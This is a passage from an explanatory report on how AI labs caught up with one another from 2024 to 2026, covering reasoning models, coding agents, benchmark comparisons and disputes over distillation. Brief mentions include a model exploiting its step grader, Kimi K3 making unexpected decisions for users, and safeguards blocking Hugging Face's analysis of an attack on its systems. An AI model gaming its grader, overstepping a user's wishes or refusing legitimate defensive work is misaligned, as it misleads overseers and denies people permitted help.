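But the literature offered several possible routes, and rivals had to find out which one worked. DeepSeek tried training a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, but gave up because steps were hard to define and judge, and the model could easily exploit the grader. It also tried a tree search like the one in the Go program AlphaGo, which ran into trouble because a text can continue in far more ways than a board game. Moonshot succeeded without either technique. It began by fine-tuning on long examples of reasoning, and *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* reports that it added a second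 round of reinforcement learning to shorten the answers, which cut their length on AIME by about 20%.

OpenAI's announcement would have helped with this choice. It confirmed that large-scale reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked, and it gave other labs scores to aim for. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has made a breakthrough, others know it is possible and put more effort into it. Training R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 chips, just over eight days, so a team with a base model and working software could have made several attempts in the ten weeks between o1-preview and R1-Lite-Preview.

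It is less clear how many rivals were already working on reasoning models. Cloutier and colleagues say that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on using more computation per answer. DeepSeek gives no start date for its project, but its paper describes an experiment that may have been run before o1-preview came out. Reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model from August 2024, raised the model's AIME 2024 score to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. The wording could also mean only that the base model was older than o1-preview. If DeepSeek did run the experiment before o1-preview's release, it had found the central idea independently.

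Another possible explanation for DeepSeek's speed is that it trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. However its results are interpreted, the experiment helps test this explanation, because its base model dates from August 2024, before o1's release, and could not have learned from o1's answers. DeepSeek denies copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledges that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure R1 had not been trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that other labs' replications suggested DeepSeek's method was good enough without them.

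The near-simultaneous releases also suggest that the idea was within reach of several labs. DeepSeek and Moonshot published on the same day, so neither could have copied the other's paper, yet both used reinforcement learning with fairly simple rewards for correct answers. They had read the same research and the same announcement from OpenAI, so they did not discover the method fully independently. Most likely, good base models and public research had brought several labs close to this approach, and o1 persuaded them to concentrate on it. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how closely the two labs' methods resemble o1's.

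The method spread further after DeepSeek published it. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* describes Open-Reasoner-Zero, which released its code, data and weights. It used ordinary PPO with simple rewards, which is more evidence that GRPO was not essential. Alibaba's Qwen 3 came out 14 weeks after R1, and its largest models went through a similar sequence of training stages. Smaller developers could also fine-tune their models on R1's visible reasoning, which OpenAI had not allowed them to do with o1's.

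DeepSeek's method depends on checking millions of answers quickly, which became a greater limitation as developers turned to agents, because tests of real software take a long time to run. DeepSeek therefore did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and R1 improved on V3 by only seven points on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 41 on AIME. R1 also could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. Anthropic had put less effort into mathematics benchmarks and more into making Claude good at programming, and it released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, on the same day as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

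## The coding agents of 2025 and 2026: who caught up and who did not

Claude Code, which Anthropic made generally available in May 2025, let a Claude model work as an agent on a programmer's own files. To fix a bug, an agent may search the code, edit a file, run the tests, read the error messages and try again, sometimes for hours. A separate program, called the harness, carries out the model's commands, returns the results and controls what information the model receives at each step, including how much of its earlier work.

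Long tasks require high reliability. If a model avoids serious mistakes in 99% of its steps and cannot repair the ones it makes, its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. Real agents notice and undo some of their errors, so this calculation overstates how often they fail. Even so, a small improvement in a model can make an agent far more useful, and two models that look equal on short tests can differ greatly on long ones.

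Cloutier and colleagues credit Anthropic with being the first to get both the model and the harness right. They write that most experts date the agentic era from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, because of the model's reliability. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than three weeks later, and it scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their four benchmarks of agentic work, but users still had a better experience with Opus 4.5. They say this was because Codex, OpenAI's harness, was crude by comparison, and because OpenAI was also busy with side projects such as web browsers.

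An unsuitable harness can even make a good model unreliable. Kimi (2026), the Moonshot AI team that builds the Kimi models, warns that Kimi K3 may become highly unstable if the harness doesn't pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it, because Moonshot trained K3 with that reasoning in its context.

### How quickly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google matched one another

Cloutier and colleagues count a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic every 51 days on average in this period, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning-model period and every 213 days before that. At this pace neither company led for long, and often neither led clearly. In July 2026, Moonshot published scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on eight coding benchmarks, and each model beat the other on four.

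The two companies also improved at the same things at about the same time. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests agents on realistic command-line tasks. In announcing its own model, Amazon (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 13% on this test and Opus 4.8 scored 21%. Their successors, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, scored 58% and 65%. Neither company publishes its training methods, so they probably made most of this progress separately.

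Google had a smaller part in the competition over coding agents, but by October 2026 it was level with OpenAI on broader tests. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing firm. Opus 5.5 scored 58, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the updated Fable 5.1 all scored 53.

### Moonshot and Z.ai

The most successful followers were Chinese developers of open-weight models. In April 2026, 4.8 months after the release of Opus 4.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed it on Cloutier and colleagues' combined score, with 56.3. GPT-5.2 was harder to pass, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did so in June, six months after GPT-5.2's release, with 72.4.

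Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July, about five weeks after Fable 5 came out. These are some of the scores it published:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 46.2 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.3 | 82.7 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| FrontierSWE (software engineering) | 81.2 | 67.3 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
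| SWE Marathon (extended coding) | 42.0 | 13.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 91.2 | – | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Toolathlon-Verified (using software tools) | 73.2 | 59.9 | 77.9 | 74.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 43.5 | – | 53.3 | 44.5 |

K3 beat Fable 5 on about a third of the 35 tests, and it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on six of the eight coding tests. The comparison was not strictly controlled, because the models ran in different harnesses and Moonshot took some scores from other testers. When Fable 5 refused a request, the older Opus 4.8 sometimes answered instead, which may have lowered Fable's scores.

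A comparison that ran every model in the same harness gave a similar result for software engineering. *Hugging Face's latest report* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, gives DeepSWE scores of 69% for K3 and Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, 70% for Fable 5 and 74% for the best model. GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task, compared with $13.41 for Fable 5.

In response to K3, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China's lag had shrunk to "a matter of weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). That is true only of K3's best results. Moonshot itself wrote that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts K3 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out.

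K3.1 Pro came closer. Moonshot offered it through its own service on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. It is K3 with much more reinforcement learning, so any difference between the two models comes from the later stages of training. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, lists results from Artificial Analysis:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
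|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (cybersecurity) | 58% | 95% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47% | 52% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |
| CritPt (physics) | 23% | 25% |

The extra training made K3 a much better agent but added little to its scientific knowledge and reasoning. In Moonshot's own tests of scientific work at the command line, K3.1 Pro scored 38%, against 63% for Opus 5.5 and 68% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro an overall score of 55, behind only Opus 5.5. According to Willison, no open-weight model had ever scored so high relative to frontier models.

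Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* cited K3, released ten weeks later, as a sign of how quickly such a lead can shrink. K3 was poor evidence for this because its launch scores did not cover cybersecurity. K3.1 Pro's 95% on the cybersecurity test is better evidence, but it comes from one public test that may not measure the capabilities Amodei had in mind.

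### What Moonshot published about its methods

Moonshot describes its methods in much more detail than its closed rivals do. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), a report on the first K2 model, describes a mixture of experts with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) = 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

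slightly less than DeepSeek V3. Moonshot used Muon, a newer procedure for adjusting the weights that gets more out of each token but can make training unstable. Its engineers added a correction that keeps the scores inside the attention layers from growing too large, and they report that the loss never jumped during the run. They then generated a large number of practice tasks for agents and used reinforcement learning in both real and simulated environments.

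K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 experts, of which it uses 16 at a time. One new component reduces the computation attention needs on long texts, and another lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers. Moonshot also changed how it spreads work among the experts. K3 calculates the allocation directly from the distribution of the experts' scores, which leaves engineers one less setting to choose than in DeepSeek V3, where a bias for each expert was adjusted step by step.

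Moonshot estimates that these changes, along with better data and training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into performance. The two models came out a year apart, so this gain was close to the threefold yearly improvement that Epoch AI estimates for the field. K3's much greater size must also have improved its performance.

The launch post gives no figure for K3's training compute. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Moonshot later published the weights with a technical report and some of its software for fast attention and for running agents at scale. Late in the project, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work optimising kernels, the small programs that run calculations on the chips.

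### Which models people preferred in daily work

Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable 5 to K3 for their daily work, even though K3 scored higher on their combined benchmark. They think Anthropic has built better products around its model, but they attribute the mismatch mainly to the benchmarks, because developers can train models on tasks that closely resemble the public ones. Moonshot also acknowledges "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the two leading closed models, and warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf.

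Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, gave a more detailed account in *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast with Lambert. He found K3's code simpler and easier to read than code from OpenAI's models, but when he checked it with Codex, Codex found unusual cases that K3 had missed. He put K3 at about the level of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 for this kind of work. He used GLM-5.2 for routine cleanup, mostly because he had access to a very fast version of it. Brand also helped Cloutier and colleagues choose their benchmarks, so these opinions are not entirely independent.

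Part of K3's disadvantage came from Moonshot's overloaded service, which Brand said made K3 much slower than OpenAI's model. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch because it lacked computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

Open-weight models were sometimes more useful. According to Brand, Hugging Face tried to use GPT and Claude to analyse an attack on its systems, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so the company used the less capable GLM instead.

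### Why the Chinese developers kept pace

Lambert had expected the gap to widen as training became more expensive, and he and Brand could only guess why it had not. On a visit to Chinese labs in April 2026, they found teams of two or three hundred young researchers who all seemed to be working on a single model. These companies also had far fewer users than OpenAI or Anthropic, so they could devote more of their chips to research and training. A Moonshot engineer told Lambert that it helped to be catching up instead of advancing the frontier.

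The labs probably also had more compute than a year earlier. American export controls limited their access to the best chips, but Lambert believed smuggling and the use of chips in other countries had increased a lot. Chinese-made chips were also becoming more common. They are especially useful for running models, which takes up much of the time in reinforcement learning. Brand added that Chinese labs seemed to be buying more training data from outside companies. Both thought distillation helped somewhat, but much less than critics claimed.

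### Meta's Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta had far more chips than Moonshot or DeepSeek, yet it fell behind in 2025. On 5 April it released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training. Meta had replaced the dense design of Llama 3 with a mixture of experts. Behemoth had about 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active, and Meta said its training data exceeded 30 trillion tokens. That works out to at least 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16 times the training compute of DeepSeek V3.

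Maverick first appeared in second place on Chatbot Arena, but Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked far lower. Cloutier and colleagues write that Maverick soon ended the momentum that DeepSeek's R1 had given to open models.

Meta never released Behemoth. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that the company had postponed it because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. In July, SemiAnalysis suggested several technical causes. To save computation, Meta had split long texts into blocks for the attention layers, which made it harder for the model to reason across blocks. Partway through training, it had changed how the model assigned tokens to experts. It had also switched to web pages collected by its own new crawler, and the team struggled to clean and deduplicate them. Yang had blamed similar problems for the weakness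 of OPT-175B.

These are outsiders' explanations, but they fit the fact that Meta did not lack compute. Meta reorganised its AI work in mid-2025 and hired researchers from rival labs at great expense. By October 2026, 18 months after Llama 4, it had recovered and was close to the frontier on at least one measure, a test of professional work called GDPval-AA. Franzen gives a rating of 1,857 for Meta's Muse Wonder and 1,866 for Opus 5.5.

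### xAI's Grok models

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, caught up unusually fast. It built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 NVIDIA chips in about four months, then doubled it, and in February 2025 it released Grok 3, which took first place on Chatbot Arena. Its reasoning scores were less clear. On the 2025 AIME, xAI's chart credited Grok 3 with its most common answer from 64 attempts, but showed only single-attempt scores for OpenAI's o3-mini. When each model had one attempt, o3-mini was ahead at its highest setting.

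In the summer of 2026 xAI briefly drew level with the leaders again. Musk launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July and claimed that it was close to Opus 4.8, according to *Grok 4.5 and Claude 4.8 "fight" on my computer*, from the Chinese technology site TMTPost. Six weeks later, Grok 4.6 matched Claude Opus 5 with a score of 59 on Artificial Analysis's index of agentic work, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). It also scored 70.8% on the coding benchmark CursorBench, against 70.5% for Fable 5, and cost $2.81 per task, against $17.32 for Fable, according to the same site's *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026).

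The tie did not last. In September, Musk said that the next version, Grok 4.7, was roughly as capable as Opus 5.0 but not Opus 5.1, and that xAI still had to fix how the model handled images and other media. The Chinese news site IT Home also reported in *Musk: Grok 4.9 may match Astra and Fable* (2026) that Grok 4.8 would have 2.5 trillion parameters and that xAI was training it with entirely new software. In November, he conceded that Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece, but predicted that Grok 5 could overtake it within months, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

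xAI had been improving its models throughout these months, but so had Anthropic. When the leaders release a new model every seven weeks or so, a company that needs two or three months to match each one will usually be a version or two behind, even if it improves just as fast.

### Amazon Ergo

In July 2026, Amazon began winding down most of its Nova family to focus on a new frontier model, according to *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026). The models being wound down include the top language model and the image and video generators. Amazon also closed a research lab less than two years old and moved its engineers and computing power to the new project, according to *With limited computing power, Amazon cuts several in-house AI models* (Li Jia, 2026), an article for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn.

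Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* that it has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and that Amazon had assembled the team behind it 11 months before the release. Raschka found that Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier at release, about level with Fable 5. K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind.

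Amazon compared Ergo with its main rivals on public benchmarks, running most of the tests itself:

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0 | 73.3 | 62.2 | 76.4 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 36.9 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 58.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 30.2 | 69.9 | 62.3 | 65.5 |
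| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 5.7 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 67.9 |

Ergo and K3.1 Pro both beat Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE and AutomationBench. On FrontierSWE v2, however, no open-weight model scored much more than half as high as the weakest closed model in the table. Amazon found a wider gap on its private set of very long tasks, where K3.1 Pro scored 13 and Fable 5.2 scored 73. These gaps could explain why people who used open-weight models all day rated them lower than their scores on popular benchmarks would suggest. Small weaknesses add up over a long job, and developers have had less chance to tune their models for the newest and hardest tests.

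## Learning from a rival's outputs: distillation

Another explanation, offered by American companies and officials, is that Chinese developers kept pace by distilling Claude, GPT and other American models, which means training on their answers. Distillation has been cheap and common since early 2023. The dispute is about how much of a follower's performance it explains.

### Matching probabilities and copying answers

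Distillation first had a narrower meaning. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described how to train a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to every possible output. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. The student's loss is

L = −(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + …),

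where p₁, p₂ and so on are the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets are equal. The student therefore learns that Canberra is right, and also that Sydney is a more tempting mistake than Melbourne.

Rivals can't do this through a paid service, because the service doesn't give them the probabilities they would need. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Rivals can instead buy written answers and train a model to predict them, which is what most people now mean by distillation.

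This works because the answers are samples from the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher completed the sentence 1,000 times, it would write Canberra about 900 times, Sydney 80 times and Melbourne 20 times. The student's average loss over those answers would be the same as in the formula. A student can therefore learn the same information from written answers as from the probabilities, but it needs many more examples. A developer can also discard wrong answers before training, so the student may perform better than the teacher does on average.

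A company that sells access to a model has to show customers the model's answers, but it can hide the reasoning that precedes them. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from the start. Google at first showed Gemini's reasoning and later hid it, probably because it feared distillation, according to Lambert.

### The imitation models of 2023

Alpaca, a language model that researchers at Stanford University released in March 2023, made the method famous. The researchers started with 175 human-written example tasks from an earlier project, Self-Instruct, and had one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models produce 52,000 more, with answers, for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on these for less than $100. In a blind comparison, they preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

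Vicuna followed within weeks. Its developers spent around $300 fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Using GPT-4 as the judge, they reported that Vicuna reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

In May, Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. On standard benchmarks, however, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that were common in the fine-tuning data.

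On a test of factual questions, LLaMA-13B scored 20 before training on ChatGPT's outputs, and ChatGPT scored 31. Training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations lowered LLaMA's score to 15, while training on a few thousand ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions raised it to 27. The broad training taught the model ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not the knowledge behind its answers, and raters who did not check the facts were easily impressed. The researchers found that starting from a better base model helped much more than adding imitation data.

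### What DeepSeek-R1 passed on

Reasoning models turned out to be much better teachers. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly R1's own worked solutions. Epoch AI gives these scores for the four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
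| Qwen2.5 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On AIME, distillation worked far better than reinforcement learning alone for a model the size of the largest student. The student achieved 91% of R1's score, while a Qwen model of the same size trained only with reinforcement learning scored 47.0%.

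It was also very cheap. Epoch AI puts the training examples at about 4 billion tokens, so one pass through them with the 32-billion-parameter model takes

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) = 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

about a hundredth of the training compute of LLaMA-13B. Epoch AI classes this as distillation in the strict sense, but DeepSeek describes ordinary fine-tuning on written answers, so anyone with enough of R1's text could have done the same.

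These results are more consistent with the Berkeley study than they first appear. Qwen2.5's training data contained 18 times as much text as LLaMA-13B's, so the students already had much of the knowledge they needed. R1's examples were largely mathematics and other problems with checkable answers, much like the tests. The students trailed R1 by more on GPQA, which requires scientific knowledge, than on MATH. The smallest scored 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%.

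### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training R1 on the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek denies. Anthropic made a more detailed accusation on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had violated its terms of service through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, it described in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The table gives the minimum number of exchanges Anthropic attributes to each company.

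| Company | Reported in February | Reported in September | Period of the later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

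The companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at programming, using tools and working as an agent. According to Anthropic, Alibaba collected written reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to train three generations of Qwen. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new model, and it moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

These figures come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't check, and Anthropic has an interest in the matter as a competitor and a supporter of export controls. The counts also overstate the amount of training data, because some of the exchanges were requests from DeepSeek's and Moonshot's own customers that the two companies had passed on to Claude. Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges.

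None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not replied when the state-owned Global Times asked for comment on a similar accusation in June. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later named SenseTime as another of the seven companies.

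The most disputed accusation concerned Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July 2026, a week after its launch, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build it (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China rejected the claim and said that its AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Randy Xia of Moonshot joked that building a frontier model in the 15 days between the two releases would be a Guinness record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Fable 5 first came out about five weeks before K3, which still left Moonshot little time to collect answers and train on them.

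Outside researchers also said evidence was lacking, as Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*. Anthropic's September report did not settle the question. It describes the campaigns as targeting its Opus models, and the attempt on Fable that it describes in detail was by Z.ai, which gave up because of Fable's safeguards.

Three American security agencies repeated the claim about K3 that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They called distillation the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies. Some of their dates are wrong, however. They list Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before either model was released, and GPT-5 did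 not come out until August. DeepSeek could have used some of the listed models only for later updates to R1 and V3, not for the original versions.

OpenAI then accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

### How much distillation helped

Lambert used Anthropic's February figures to consider how much the data could help a developer. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3. He concluded that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training but was probably not crucial. He also noted that buying answers is a way to get more compute, which is useful to companies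 that have money but cannot buy enough chips.

The September figures weaken part of this assessment. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks were 80 times its earlier total, so its use of Claude no longer looks like a small experiment. But Lambert's main argument does not depend on volume. His *How distillation is used today* explains that developers mostly use a rival's answers in fine-tuning, to start teaching a model how to behave in a new kind of task. A long period of reinforcement learning follows, and it accounts for a growing share of the final performance.

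Reinforcement learning is hard to replace with a rival's outputs because the model being trained has to produce the attempts itself, which takes most of the compute. A rival's model could still grade them, and the technology writer Ben Thompson argued in July that such grading was making distillation more important. Lambert replied that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, so paying a model like Fable to grade them all would be slow and extremely expensive. Anthropic caught Z.ai using Claude to judge its models' outputs and DeepSeek using it for grading tasks, so developers do use rivals' models as graders, at least on a small scale.

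Lambert also doubts that the strongest model is always the best teacher. The leading public collection of reasoning examples came from QwQ-32B, a small and by then old Alibaba model. Many researchers had tried to build a better collection with answers from stronger models, but he knew of none who had succeeded. He and Brand add that GLM-5.2 and K3 have open weights, so anyone could catch up with them by training on their outputs if distillation were enough, but nobody had done so.

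Others think distillation matters more. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that an American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no scores.

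The venture capital firm Sequoia argues in *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* that distillation cannot explain all of China's lead in open models, but that it does shorten the expensive last step from a strong base model to one near the frontier. American developers also use distillation this way. Thinking Machines, a San Francisco start-up, pretrained its Inkling model independently and then began fine-tuning it on data from Kimi K2.5.

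### Ho's estimate of the compute saved

Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses, without much confidence, that distillation lets a developer come close to the frontier across a broad range of tasks with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of four, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would still need 2.5 times as much as it had.

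The R1 results suggest much larger savings on particular tests. Without distillation, a developer would need several times more pretraining compute to reach the same score on GPQA, and more than a hundred times as much on MATH. Ho does not trust these figures as a general guide because they differ so much, so he looked for models that had stayed good at many things. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from its larger ones. The mini models probably have several times fewer parameters, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of comparisons.

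This is thin evidence, as Ho says. One example measures savings in data and the other in parameters, and neither is easy to convert into compute. The mini models also do worse on tests that depend on recalling facts, so a broad comparison might show a smaller saving.

### What a distilled match proves

When Meta matched GPT-4 with Llama 3.1, it showed that it knew one way to build such a model, even if OpenAI's way was different. A developer that reaches the same scores by training on GPT-4's answers has shown that it can copy the capability, but it may not know how to produce it from scratch, because the answers do not describe OpenAI's methods. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a Qwen model on about 5,000 answers from o1 and warned that developers who relied too much on distillation would come to depend on other people's breakthroughs, AsiaOne reports.

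If the follower distilled, a short lag is therefore weaker evidence that the leader has no important undisclosed method, because distillation might let rivals match its scores within months anyway. The lag also depends on when the leader lets people use its model. Anthropic does not offer Mythos to the general public and has seen no attempts to distil it, so it can slow this kind of copying by delaying general release.

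Outperforming the teacher model does not prove that a follower has its own method, either. Lambert recalls that one version of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model outperformed the larger Opus, in his view largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from unreleased versions of Opus. Gains that are unlikely to come from training on a rival's answers are better evidence. K3.1 Pro improved on K3 through much more reinforcement learning, which Moonshot had to know how to run, whatever data it started from.

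The clearest test is whether a follower keeps its pace after losing access to the teacher. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, an essay from June 2026, predicts that this would not badly hamper Chinese labs. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects that it would set some labs back temporarily and hurt independent labs more than large technology companies that have plenty of their own data.

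American companies have since made distillation harder. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes the text less useful for training another model. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also restricted changes to earlier parts of a conversation, because such changes could expose the reasoning. The security agencies advised companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation.

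Governments have done less about distillation itself, which is not illegal. When American officials raised the issue in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific. In September, China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). By mid-October, Washington had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation, as Zhou notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

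The first signs of an effect came in November. Z.ai missed its target of releasing GLM-5.5 that month, partly because of the new safeguards, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, so the safeguards seem to have delayed it by weeks rather than many months. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model. The safeguards also slowed Moonshot, which began to distil Google's and Meta's models instead, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026).

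These reports rest on a few anonymous sources, but they suggest that distillation was saving both companies some time. Later delays will be harder to interpret because on 19 November the United States began requiring licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing power abroad. This could push GLM-5.5 into 2027 and Moonshot's Kimi K4 to the middle of that year.

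## How the lag is measured and whether it is shrinking

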